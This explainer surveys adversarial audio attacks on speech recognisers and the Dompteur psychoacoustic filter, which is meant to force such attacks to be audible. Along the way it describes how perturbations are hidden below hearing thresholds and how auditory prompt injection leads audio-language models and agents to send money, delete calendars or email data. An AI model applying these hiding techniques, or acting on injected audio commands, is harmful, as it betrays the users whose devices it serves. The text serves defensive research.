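# Psychoacoustic filtering: defenses that force adversarial audio to be audible

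## Which sounds do people miss, and how do attackers hide in them?

Psychoacoustic filtering defends speech recognisers against adversarial audio. A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, turns recorded speech into text for uses such as voice assistants, dictation and captioning. To make adversarial audio, an attacker adds a usually faint sound, called the perturbation, to an ordinary recording. People hear the original speech or music and little else, but the recogniser outputs a sentence the attacker chose. Before the recogniser processes a recording, the filter deletes the parts that people cannot hear, and the filter's designers retrain the recogniser on what is left. An attacker can still succeed, but in theory only with a perturbation that people can hear. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes the main system of this kind, which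 has the same name as the paper.

Psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, gives good estimates of which sounds a listener will miss. Engineers have long used these estimates to compress music. In 2018 attackers used the compression model to decide where to put their perturbations. In 2021 the defense used the same kind of model to remove sounds that people wouldn't hear.

### From recording to text

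A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Speech recognition commonly uses 16,000 of these numbers per second. Most recognisers first cut this waveform into short overlapping frames and apply a Fourier transform, which splits each frame into its component frequencies. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Each cell, called a time-frequency bin, holds the strength of one narrow frequency range during one frame.

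Kaldi, the open-source toolkit on which Eisenhofer and colleagues built Dompteur, turns the spectrogram into text in two more stages. First, a neural network takes the logarithms of the strengths and estimates how probable each speech sound is in each frame. A decoder then uses those estimates and a statistical model of which words tend to follow which to search for the most likely sequence of words. Other designs, including the Lingvo system discussed below, combine these stages in one network that produces the text directly.

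Engineers train such a network by gradient descent. They measure how far its output is from the correct answer, calculate how a small change in each internal weight would affect that error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many thousands of times. An attacker with a copy of the network can use the same method to adjust the recording instead of the weights, until the output matches the sentence the attacker wants. Given a recording x with transcript y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that the recogniser transcribes x′ = x + δ as a chosen text y′. The altered recording x′ is called a targeted adversarial example. Eisenhofer and colleagues give the example of a recording of "Play the Beatles" that is transcribed as "Unlock the front door". An untargeted attack, which only has to cause any error, is much easier and mostly produces misspellings.

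Two measurements recur throughout this literature. The word error rate (WER) counts how many words one would have to change to turn the recogniser's output into a reference text:

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "unlock the front door" and the output is "unlock front doors", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the WER is 2 out of 4, or 50%. To judge an attack, researchers use the attacker's sentence as the reference, so a perfect attack has a WER of 0%. The WER can exceed 100%, typically when an attack fails and the recogniser outputs an original sentence much longer than the attacker's, because every surplus word counts as an insertion.

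The other measurement concerns noise and is expressed in decibels (dB). A decibel value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of energies, so ten times the energy is 10 dB more, a hundred times is 20 dB more, and double is about 3 dB more. The level of a sound in a room is, by convention, relative to a sound with a pressure of 20 micropascals, which is close to the faintest tone a young person can detect. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000) puts the threshold of pain at about 140 dB on this scale.

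The segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNRseg) compares the energy of the original recording with that of the perturbation, segment by segment, and averages the results:

SNRseg = (10 / K) × Σ log₁₀(Eₖ / Pₖ)

K is the number of segments, which Eisenhofer and colleagues make 16 milliseconds long, and Eₖ and Pₖ are the sums of the squared samples of the original and of the perturbation in segment k. Suppose a recording has a loud segment, in which the speech has 1,000 times the energy of the perturbation (30 dB), and a quiet one, in which the two have equal energy (0 dB). Its SNRseg is 15 dB. If the perturbation were equally strong in both segments, a plain signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) over the whole recording would be 27 dB, because nearly all of the speech energy would be in the loud segment. A lower SNRseg means a noisier attack, and a value below zero means that the perturbation is stronger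 than the original, on average across segments.

### What the ear misses

Some sounds are too faint to hear even in a silent room. How faint depends on the frequency, and Painter and Spanias give a standard approximation for a young listener with acute hearing. With f in kilohertz, the absolute threshold of hearing in decibels is

T(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 11 dB at 10,000 Hz. The ear is near its most sensitive at 3,300 Hz, and a 100 Hz tone needs about 600 times as much energy as a 3,300 Hz tone to be heard.

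Other sounds raise the threshold of hearing, an effect called masking. It arises largely in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, where each frequency makes a different place along a membrane vibrate most strongly. The membrane behaves like a bank of overlapping filters, and a strong sound within one filter's range keeps us from hearing a weaker one there. Each range, called a critical band, is about 100 Hz wide for center frequencies up to 500 Hz and about a fifth of the center frequency above that. Because the ear doesn't treat equal distances in hertz as equal, psychoacousticians use the Bark scale, on which one unit is one critical band.

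Frequency masking, the stronger effect for the attacks described here, happens while both sounds are present. It is greatest within the masker's critical band and extends into neighbouring bands, further upwards in frequency than downwards. Noise also masks a tone much better than a tone masks noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias report, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB hid a 76 dB tone at its centre, while an 80 dB tone hid a band of noise only up to 56 dB.

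Temporal masking extends the effect beyond the duration of the loud sound. After the loud sound stops, the ear takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to recover its sensitivity. To a small extent, a loud sound can also mask a faint one that came 1 or 2 milliseconds before it, because the ear takes time to process a sound.

These facts made music compression possible. An encoder estimates the hearing threshold for each moment of a recording and stores the sound just precisely enough to keep the rounding errors below that threshold. MP3 works this way, and *Perceptual Audio Coding* (Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of such methods as ubiquitous. MP3 is part of MPEG-1, an international standard from the early 1990s that includes detailed procedures for computing the threshold. Attackers and defenders both use procedures derived from these.

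### Computing a hearing threshold

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) give a compact version of the calculation in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They start with the power spectrum, computing the energy in every frequency bin for each frame of 2,048 samples and converting it to decibels. They then shift each frame's spectrum so that its strongest bin is at 96 dB, a convention that substitutes for the unknown playback volume.

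The next step is to find the maskers. A bin qualifies if it is a local peak, exceeds the threshold in quiet, and is the strongest within half a Bark of itself. The algorithm adds the energy of the bin's two neighbours to its own. MPEG-1's first psychoacoustic model also sorts maskers into tones and noises and gives the noises more masking power. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which gives a lower, more conservative threshold.

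Each masker then gets its own threshold curve. At the masker's frequency, the curve lies 6.025 + 0.275b decibels below the masker's level, where b is the masker's position in Bark. The curve drops by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. It drops by the same amount towards higher frequencies, less 0.37 dB per Bark for every decibel by which the masker exceeds 40 dB. Finally, the calculation converts these curves and the threshold in quiet from decibels to energies, adds them up bin by bin, and converts the sum back to decibels to get the hearing threshold for the frame.

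For example, a 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz is at 8.51 on the Bark scale, so its masking curve peaks 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.51 = 8.4 dB below it, at 51.6 dB. Because the masker is 20 dB above 40 dB, the curve falls by 27 − 0.37 × 20 = 19.6 dB per Bark toward higher frequencies. At 1,200 Hz, which is 1.19 Bark higher, it has fallen by 23.3 dB, to 28.3 dB. The curve is steeper toward lower frequencies, and at 800 Hz, which is 1.37 Bark lower, it has fallen by 37 dB, to 14.7 dB.

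| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Masker's own curve | Hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 4.2 dB | 14.7 dB | 15.0 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.4 dB | 51.6 dB | 51.6 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 2.7 dB | 28.3 dB | 28.3 dB |
| 3,000 Hz | −4.6 dB | negligible | −4.6 dB |

A faint 25 dB tone would be plainly audible on its own at any of these frequencies. With the masker playing, the tone is still audible at 800 Hz, where it is 10 dB above the threshold, but inaudible at 1,200 Hz, where it is 3 dB below it. At 3,000 Hz the masker makes no difference.

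The thresholds are estimates, and they depend partly on playback volume, which an audio file doesn't specify. Herre and Dick (2019), in *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, point out that turning the volume up or down shifts the threshold in quiet relative to the recording, and that small loudspeakers distort sound in ways that upset the masking the model assumes. Designers of audio encoders therefore leave a safety margin. The model also differs from experimental results. In the worked example the threshold is only 8.4 dB below the tone, but Painter and Spanias report that a tone typically has to exceed a band of noise by 21 to 28 dB to hide it. A noise-like perturbation that just meets the threshold under a pure tone may therefore be audible. Speech is a mixture of tones and noise, so the size of this error in practice is hard to predict from the formulas.

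### Attacks built on the thresholds

The first attacks that could make a modern neural speech recogniser output any chosen sentence borrowed their limit on changes from attacks on images. Image attacks cap the change to any single pixel, and people see no difference if the cap is low enough. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead capped the change to any single sample of the audio waveform, and their attack worked, but people could hear the changes.

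The table above shows why. A cap on the waveform counts 25 dB at 800 Hz and 25 dB at 1,200 Hz as the same amount of change, though a listener would hear only one of them. As Qin and colleagues observe, it also spreads the perturbation evenly over the recording, so the pauses between words, where nothing masks it, get as much of it as the words do. The cap is therefore too loose in pauses and needlessly tight during loud vowels, where a much stronger perturbation would go unheard.

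In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) made DeepSpeech, another neural recogniser, output "open the door" for 100 recordings, once with only a limit on the perturbation's total energy and once with an added penalty based on the hearing threshold. Both versions succeeded every time. With the penalty, the perturbation had about 2.4 times as much energy (the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB), yet the speech quality score rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5. The score comes from a program that imitates listeners' judgements, so it is weaker evidence than a listening test.

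A hiding attack aims to keep its perturbation below the hearing thresholds of the recording that carries it. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) were the first to build those thresholds into such an attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They attacked the speech recognizer Kaldi, and a partial reverse engineering of the Amazon Echo's firmware suggested to them that the Echo used it too. The attack computes the original recording's thresholds once, using the model from MP3. At every step of gradient descent, it scales the change in each time-frequency bin by the room left below the threshold, and doesn't change bins where no room is left. In one example, Kaldi transcribed the altered recording of a newspaper sentence about a Disney building project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

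The restriction made the attack less accurate. On 70 recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, 500 rounds without the thresholds brought the WER against the attacker's sentence down to 1.43%, but the perturbation overshot the thresholds by 11.62 dB on average. With the thresholds, the overshoot fell to 7.04 dB and the WER rose to 64.29%. Schönherr and colleagues then matched the timing of the target sentence to the sounds already in the recording, which lowered the WER to 36.43% and the overshoot to 5.49 dB.

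The attack overshoots the thresholds partly because these figures come from a setting with a tolerance of 20 dB, which let it exceed the threshold by that much in any bin. When Schönherr and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, 500 rounds were far too few, and the WER averaged 138%. Even then the perturbation overshot by 3.05 dB, because a change in one bin leaks into the bins beside it. More rounds helped in a separate trial, which allowed up to 5,000 and used sentences short enough for the recording. There the attack failed in 2 of 100 cases for speech with a tolerance of 40 dB, and in 9 of 100 in the worst setting, music with no tolerance. "Hidden" in this literature thus means close to the threshold more often than strictly below it, though the listeners whom Schönherr and colleagues asked to transcribe the results never made out the attacker's sentence.

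Their figures also show that a plain signal-to-noise ratio tracks audibility poorly. By that measure, the attack with a tolerance of 20 dB was quieter than the one with no tolerance (21.76 against 19.38 dB), but it was noisier when measured against the thresholds. SNRseg is a somewhat better guide because loud passages do not make up for noise in quiet ones, but it also ignores frequency and masking.

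Schönherr and colleagues briefly considered MP3 compression as a countermeasure. Compressing their adversarial examples garbled the attacker's sentence but did not restore the original. They guessed that a recogniser trained on compressed speech would still be open to attack, but in the audible range, and they meant this as a limitation.

At about the same time, Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a then state-of-the-art recogniser with no separate decoder like Kaldi's. Their attack has two stages. The first searches for any small perturbation that produces the target sentence, with a cap on the waveform as in the older work. The second replaces the cap with a penalty on every bin in which the perturbation exceeds the hearing threshold. The penalty's weight increases whenever the attack succeeds and decreases when it fails. Qin and colleagues found the first stage necessary because a large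 perturbation is very hard to bring under the threshold afterwards.

They tested this on 1,000 audiobook recordings, each with a different target sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 target sentences exactly, but got only 58.6% of the sentences entirely right on the unaltered recordings. Listeners seldom noticed anything when they heard one of the altered recordings by itself.

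Both attacks were limited in practice because the attacker needed full knowledge of the recogniser and had to feed it the sound file directly, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. When Qin and colleagues simulated the echoes of a room, the success rate of their hidden perturbations dropped to zero. Preparing the perturbation for many simulated rooms at once brought the rate back to about half, but made the perturbation much easier to hear.

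Kaldi and the 2019 version of Lingvo are old systems now, but researchers still use the technique. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, applied it to speech enhancement, the software that removes background noise in hearing aids and phone calls. The output is sound, so a successful attack makes the cleaned-up voice say a different sentence from the one that went in. They transcribed the output with several versions of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper and compared the text with the attacker's sentence. Against a network that maps noisy speech straight to clean speech, a hiding attack with a tolerance of 20 dB and a moderate limit on total energy reached a WER of 20%. With no tolerance the WER was 137%, so the strict threshold again defeated the attack, at least within the 150 rounds they allowed. A diffusion model,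 which builds its output in many small steps that include random noise, resisted the attack better, with a WER of 80% at the same 20 dB tolerance and energy limit.

It is less certain how well these perturbations were hidden. Makarov and colleagues ran no listening test. At the 20 dB setting, an automatic quality score comparing the attacked recording with the original was 3.2, against 4.6 for their faintest perturbations, which mostly failed to change the sentence. They computed the hearing thresholds with code that Eisenhofer and colleagues released as part of Dompteur. Lea Schönherr co-authored the papers on the 2018 attack, the defense and the 2025 attack.

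## Why settle for attacks that people can hear?

In 2018 Schönherr and colleagues guessed that a recogniser trained on MP3-compressed speech would still fall to audible attacks, and they counted this against the idea. Three years later Eisenhofer and colleagues made it the goal. They accept that some adversarial examples will always get through, and ask only that people be able to hear them. Their argument has four steps:

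1. Attackers who knew how a defense worked have beaten every defense so far.
2. An attacker who controls the input can always replace it with a recording of the spoken command, so nobody can put a limit on the amount of perturbation.
3. A hidden attack does its harm because nobody notices it.
4. A defense should therefore restrict the kind of perturbation that works, whatever its size, so that a successful attack is an audible one.

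### The record of earlier defenses

The best evidence for the first premise is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). They picked thirteen defenses that had passed review at leading machine-learning conferences and beat them all. Almost all of the papers that proposed them had included adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense, but those attacks were too weak.

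Only one of the thirteen defenses concerned speech. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should match for ordinary speech but not for an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues designed their attack to produce the attacker's chosen text in both transcripts, with the cut at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording. The attack fooled the recogniser and the detector every time. The defense raised the typical attack's largest change to the waveform from 41 to 46 steps, on a scale of 65,536.

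A newer detector was harder to evade, though its detection rate also fell. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take in sound and text together and can answer questions or operate other software. Their detector measures how heavily the model draws on the audio compared with the user's instructions. It caught 93% of attacks at first, and 69% once the attacker knew about it and reduced the model's reliance on the audio. That change lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points.

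The argument requires only that nobody had a defense they could rely on. This record doesn't support a claim about "every defense", because twelve of the thirteen defenses were for images, and Tramèr and colleagues say that the underlying techniques may have some merit. The record is also a reason for caution about Dompteur, because its designers wrote the adaptive attack used to test it, as did the designers of most of the thirteen.

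### An attacker without limits

The second premise is hard to dispute. If someone plays a clear recording of "unlock the front door", a recogniser that outputs those words is correct, and one that didn't would be useless to the door's owner. Stopping this attack requires something other than better transcription, such as checking who is speaking. Tramèr and colleagues relied on a similar point when they examined the speech detector. Its designers had reported that an attack with no limit on distortion sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, since an attacker who can add any amount of noise should eventually succeed.

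Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore assume a very strong attacker. They know the whole system, including the filter, the network's internal weights and the training data, and want the recogniser to output one particular sentence. They may change the recording in any way and by any amount, although in practice they will try to keep the perturbation small to avoid notice. They also feed the file straight to the recogniser, so no loudspeaker or room degrades it.

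The assumption of full knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. Eisenhofer and colleagues add a practical reason: an attacker can query a secret system, build an approximate copy, and then use attacks on the copy against the original. At the time, it was doubtful that attacks would transfer this way between speech systems. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), found that adversarial examples computed by gradient descent almost never worked on a second recogniser, even one with the same design and training data. Transfer is more plausible now that companies publish the weights of models close to the ones they sell. Chen and colleagues found that between 52% and 98% of their attacks that succeeded on published models from Microsoft and Mistral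 AI also worked on the matching commercial services, depending on the kind of misbehavior.

Unlimited perturbation is a more unusual assumption. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that they follow the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), but those guidelines require limits on the attacker, because an attacker who may do anything can trivially defeat any defense. The two positions are compatible if the limit applies to what counts as a successful attack. Dompteur's attacker may add as much noise as they like, but an attack that people clearly hear doesn't count against the defense. Carlini and colleagues also note that small changes are not always the right requirement. A malware author, for example, can alter a program as much as they want provided it still does its damage.

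The drawback of this solution is that it is harder to test. Carlini and colleagues also want claims about a defense to be refutable by experiment, and a numerical limit on the waveform makes that possible. Eisenhofer and colleagues ask for perturbations that are "clearly perceptible by humans" but set no threshold, so a ratio such as the SNRseg can only suggest whether a perturbation meets that standard, and confirming it requires human listeners.

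### What counts as success

The claim for a conventional defense is that the recogniser will output the words actually spoken, as long as the perturbation stays within a stated limit. An attack that exceeds the limit may be worth knowing about, but under the guidelines it doesn't break the defense. The table compares this claim, for perturbations within the limit, with the claim for Dompteur.

| Result of the attack | Defense that promises correct transcripts | Defense that promises audible attacks |
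|---|---|---|
| The recogniser outputs the original sentence | Success | Success |
| It outputs garbled text | Failure | Success |
| It outputs the attacker's sentence, and people hear the perturbation | Failure | Success |
| It outputs the attacker's sentence, and people notice nothing | Failure | Failure |

The second row depends on how strictly one defines a successful attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the output matches the attacker's sentence exactly. An output of "unlock front door" instead of "unlock the front door" would count as a failure, although a voice assistant might well obey it. The row also leaves out untargeted attacks, which Dompteur sets aside. Garbled text is enough for an attacker who only wants to make a voice assistant useless.

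The main change is in the third row. A recogniser could output the attacker's sentence every time and still meet the new goal, as long as each attack contained enough noise for people to hear. Evaluations of this kind of defense therefore need to report both how often attacks succeed and how the successful ones sound. The adaptive attack on Dompteur often succeeded, but it needed much more noise.

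A year earlier, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) had proposed a more demanding version of the same idea for image recognition in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted any attack that got past their detectors to look to people like the attacker's intended class. If an attacker alters a picture of a 0 until the network classifies it as an 8, and people also see an 8, the network has made no error. They showed people altered photographs of house numbers that had fooled the defended network and escaped detection. When the attacker had worked from a substitute network, people saw the attacker's digit in 69.7% of the images, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary network. The effect was not reliable on a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

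The equivalent for speech would be an attack in which the listener hears "unlock the front door". Eisenhofer and colleagues call forcing attacks into this form the ultimate goal, and their own system, Dompteur, a first step towards it. Dompteur only requires that the listener hear something wrong. This is a much weaker warning, because a person can hear a hiss or crackle and blame the loudspeaker.

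### Who is listening?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a serious objection to the third premise, that the harm depends on nobody noticing, three years before Dompteur. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and where the attack would have to be indistinguishable from an innocent input, but found no compelling example. Attackers often gain from being less conspicuous, because they can deny what they did or continue for longer, but most could manage without it. If Gilmer, Adams and colleagues are right, a defense that only prevents attackers from hiding would inconvenience most of them without stopping them.

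The voice assistant was one of their closest candidates, but they thought it needed two further assumptions. Someone whose suspicion the attacker wants to avoid must be present and listening, and the assistant must not confirm the command aloud. If the attacker doesn't mind the device announcing that it has unlocked the door, they have little reason to avoid making a strange noise beforehand.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, describe an attack of this type, in which the attacker plays background noise in a public place and the assistant on a stranger's device takes it for a command. They computed noises two or four seconds long to make the model Qwen2-Audio output either a wake phrase alone or the same phrase followed by an order to delete the owner's calendar events or send somebody money. When fed directly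 to the model, the noises produced the exact text in every trial, even with the amplitude capped at a hundredth of the maximum (40 dB below full scale). A real assistant would have further safeguards, such as a separate wake-word detector or a password for payments, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge they did not model.

Forcing attacks to be audible makes sense when the device's owner is nearby, has not agreed to the attack, and could intervene. Abdullah and colleagues write that, ideally for the attacker, the victim learns of the attack only after the damage is done, if ever. An audible attack gives the victim a chance to notice sooner. How much this helps depends on the command. Someone who hears an odd noise and checks the phone may be able to restore a calendar, but may be too late if the command unlocked a door for a waiting burglar. The noise also has to seem odd. Gilmer and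 colleagues asked how much more suspicious people would find a short, unintelligible noise than a nearly perfect copy of a clean recording, and answered that it depends on the surroundings. People in a busy café may ignore the noise.

Forcing attacks to be audible doesn't help when users attack their own model. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on audio-language models. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, controls everything the model receives, and wants it to produce material its developer has forbidden. In auditory prompt injection, a third party controls only a piece of audio that somebody else gives to the model, and tries to take over the model's behavior without that person noticing. A jailbreaker has almost no need for stealth, because nobody else is listening. Chen and colleagues reviewed eight earlier methods of jailbreaking with sound and classed seven of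 them as perceptible. A filter might still make a jailbreak harder to compute, but that would be a conventional defense, judged by how many attacks it stopped.

Accomplices create the same problem. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who distorts an illegal stream of a boxing match so that copyright software won't recognise it. The viewers see the distortion and don't care. Abdullah and colleagues mention surveillance systems that turn millions of hours of phone calls into searchable text. Two callers who want to mislead such a system can agree to tolerate any amount of noise.

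Forcing attacks to be audible seems well suited to prompt injection, which Chen and colleagues describe as an attack carried out in the user's presence, though a user who is present may not be listening. In an online meeting where one participant's audio carries the attack, the others hear it live. But someone who uploads a recording of a meeting for transcription may be doing so to avoid playing it. In one of the scenarios that Chen and colleagues list, nobody listens to the audio. An agent such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines and connect to services like WhatsApp and Slack, can fetch audio from messages and web pages and process it without the user's knowledge.

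That last scenario is dangerous because agents act on what they process. Chen and colleagues got three models to run web searches, download files from the attacker, or read the user's calendar and send it by email, with average success rates between 79% and 96%. They worked hard to make the attacks sound natural, but this is unnecessary against an agent working alone. If the model follows spoken instructions, an attacker might just record the command in a clear voice. Eisenhofer and colleagues ultimately want to force attackers to use words people can understand, but even that gives no protection if nobody plays the file.

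Even then, audible noise helps a little by making an attack easier to discover, though too late to protect the first victims. If an attacker hides a command in a popular podcast in the hope that many agents will process it, a human listener may hear the noise and complain. An investigator who plays the file after an incident is also more likely to find the cause.

Forcing attacks to be audible is a suitable goal only if someone other than the attacker and their accomplices hears the sound in time to act on it. This can happen in a live meeting, or in an occupied room with a voice assistant that acts without asking for confirmation. It doesn't happen with jailbreaks or with agents that process files unattended, so defenses there have to stop the attack itself or limit what the model may do without permission.

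## How does the filter work, and does it guarantee audible attacks?

Forcing attacks to be audible can help where somebody is listening, but only if the defense succeeds. Besides the psychoacoustic filter, Dompteur has a band-pass filter, which deletes frequencies outside the main range of speech. Both filters process the recording before it reaches Kaldi's neural network, which Eisenhofer and colleagues train from scratch on the filtered speech.

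Part of the idea comes from research on image recognition, which found that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the right label, including patterns people don't recognise. A speech recogniser trained on complete recordings can likewise come to depend on sounds nobody hears, which an attacker can alter without being noticed. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare deleting these sounds to reducing a computer system's attack surface, the places where an intruder could get in.

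### From recording to filtered spectrogram

Kaldi's Fourier transform first turns the recording into a spectrogram S. The entry S(n, k), for frame n and frequency bin k, is a complex number whose absolute value is the strength of the sound and whose angle is the phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. The filter also uses the MPEG-1 model to compute a hearing threshold H(n, k) for every bin from the same recording, with a calculation like the earlier worked example.

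The filter then builds a mask M, a grid of zeros and ones:

M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

In this comparison S(n, k) stands for the bin's level, and the margin Φ is in decibels. Finally, the filter multiplies the spectrogram by the mask, bin by bin:

T(n, k) = S(n, k) × M(n, k)

Multiplying a bin by 0 empties it, while multiplying it by 1 leaves it unchanged, including anything an attacker has added.

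Take a frame with only three bins:

| Bin | Level | Threshold | Φ = −12 | Φ = 0 | Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62 dB | 40 dB | kept | kept | kept |
| Second | 45 dB | 38 dB | kept | kept | deleted |
| Third | 30 dB | 36 dB | kept | deleted | deleted |

With a margin of 0, the filter deletes only the third bin, which is 6 dB too quiet to hear. With a margin of 12, the filter keeps the second bin only if it is above 50 dB. The bin is at 45 dB, so the filter deletes it, even though it is 7 dB above the threshold and a listener would hear it. Eisenhofer and colleagues also tried negative margins, which keep some inaudible sound. Positive margins are more useful for defense because they also remove sounds that are only just audible, but they make ordinary speech harder to recognise.

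Next, the band-pass filter sets T(n, k) to zero in every bin below a lower cut-off or above an upper one. A recording with 16,000 samples per second contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, while Eisenhofer and colleagues put the range of the human voice at about 300 to 5,000 Hz. They trained new models for many combinations of cut-offs and chose a wider band, 200 to 7,000 Hz, which gave the fewest errors on ordinary speech.

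This second filter does not use the hearing threshold. Most people would hear a reasonably loud whistle at 7,500 Hz, but the whistle has no effect on the network. Removing such frequencies gives the attacker fewer frequencies to use, but it does not make a perturbation in the remaining ones easier to hear.

Eisenhofer and colleagues say that neither filter adds noteworthy computing time. Retraining is the main computational burden, and they suggest that adapting an existing network might reduce it, though they left that for later work. Their published code lets users set the margin and the cut-offs in the training, recognition and attack programs, and a separate script applies only the psychoacoustic filter to a folder of sound files. They describe the method as suitable for any speech recogniser, but tested it only on Kaldi.

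### Why the network needs retraining

The recogniser would make many more mistakes if the filter were put in front of an unchanged network. Kaldi's network works with the logarithm of each bin's strength. Zero has no logarithm, so the software has to substitute a very low number for an empty bin. A filtered spectrogram is therefore full of abrupt gaps that ordinary recordings don't have, and a network that wasn't trained on them is likely to misclassify the frame even if the missing sounds carried no information.

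Eisenhofer and colleagues measured the effect by testing three recognisers on filtered and unfiltered speech. They trained each on about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on 333 other sentences, about 42 minutes of speech. They set the filter's margin to 0. They switched the psychoacoustic filter off to test the retrained recognisers on unfiltered speech.

| Recogniser | WER on unfiltered speech | WER on filtered speech |
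|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Retrained with the psychoacoustic filter | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Retrained with both filters | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Filtering raised the unmodified recogniser's error rate by almost half. The network retrained with both filters did nearly as well on filtered speech as the original did on complete recordings, so the deleted bins can't have held much information needed to recognise speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the unmodified Kaldi relies heavily on inaudible sound. That reliance may explain its extra errors, but so may the gaps that filtering leaves in the spectrogram, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

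Eisenhofer and colleagues also conclude that the retrained network ignores inaudible sound, because its WER rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% when they switched the psychoacoustic filter off. The difference is small, about a dozen words in 42 minutes of reading (perhaps 6,000 words). They also reported the best of three training runs for each setting. But the comparison used only the inaudible sound in ordinary recordings. A network can tolerate this and still be sensitive to inaudible sound that an attacker has designed for it.

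Designed noise can cause far more transcription errors than random noise with the same amplitude limit. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) added both kinds to the input of a small version of Whisper, capping each at a thousandth of the maximum amplitude. Random noise left the WER at 5.21%, almost the same as for clean speech. Noise computed by gradient descent raised it to 38.46%.

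Dompteur's protection depends on keeping the filter on, because the filter prevents the contents of a deleted bin from influencing any network behind it, retrained or not. Retraining recovers most of the accuracy lost to filtering. Without retraining, a margin above zero would hardly be practical.

### MP3 compression as a cleaning step

Compressing a recording before recognition looks similar, and several researchers had already tried it in the hope of destroying the perturbation. MP3 was an obvious choice because it uses a model of human hearing. But the encoder stores sound less precisely instead of emptying every inaudible bin, so it may scramble a hidden perturbation and leave some of it behind.

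Researchers knew early that attacks could survive this approach. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) built attacks on DeepSpeech that still produced the chosen sentence after MP3 compression. MP3's rounding makes the steps of gradient descent hard to calculate, so they calculated each step as if the compression changed nothing. Individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. The resulting perturbations needed about 15 dB more distortion, or a peak amplitude five to six times as high by the paper's measure.

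This was an early sign that processing the input can force an attacker to add more noise, though Carlini and Wagner presented it as evidence that attacks could survive compression. Most later work judged MP3 compression by whether it restored the correct transcript.

Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, tested MP3 compression against an untargeted attack on ESPnet, a recogniser that converts sound features to text in one stage. They counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. The character error rate was 17.8% on clean speech and rose to 70.5% when they altered the network's input features. Turning the altered features back into sound lowered it to 62.2%, and compressing that sound lowered it to 57.4%. The conversion to sound therefore reduced errors more than MP3 compression did, but the transcripts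 were still very poor.

The test by Andronic and colleagues also provides little evidence about hidden perturbations. They did not try to hide the noise, which had more energy than the speech in most of the reconstructed recordings, and their attack did not account for the MP3 compression that followed. Compression made recognition worse for speech with ordinary noise, raising the character error rate from 32.7% to 51.2% when white noise was 10 dB below the speech.

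Andronic and colleagues also trained three recognisers on MP3 speech, so Dompteur wasn't the first defense to use retraining on processed recordings. The retraining made little difference. The recogniser trained on the most heavily compressed speech still had a character error rate of 55.3% on attacked recordings after compression. Because the adversarial noise was already audible, the experiment couldn't test Schönherr and colleagues' guess that such retraining pushes hidden attacks into the audible range.

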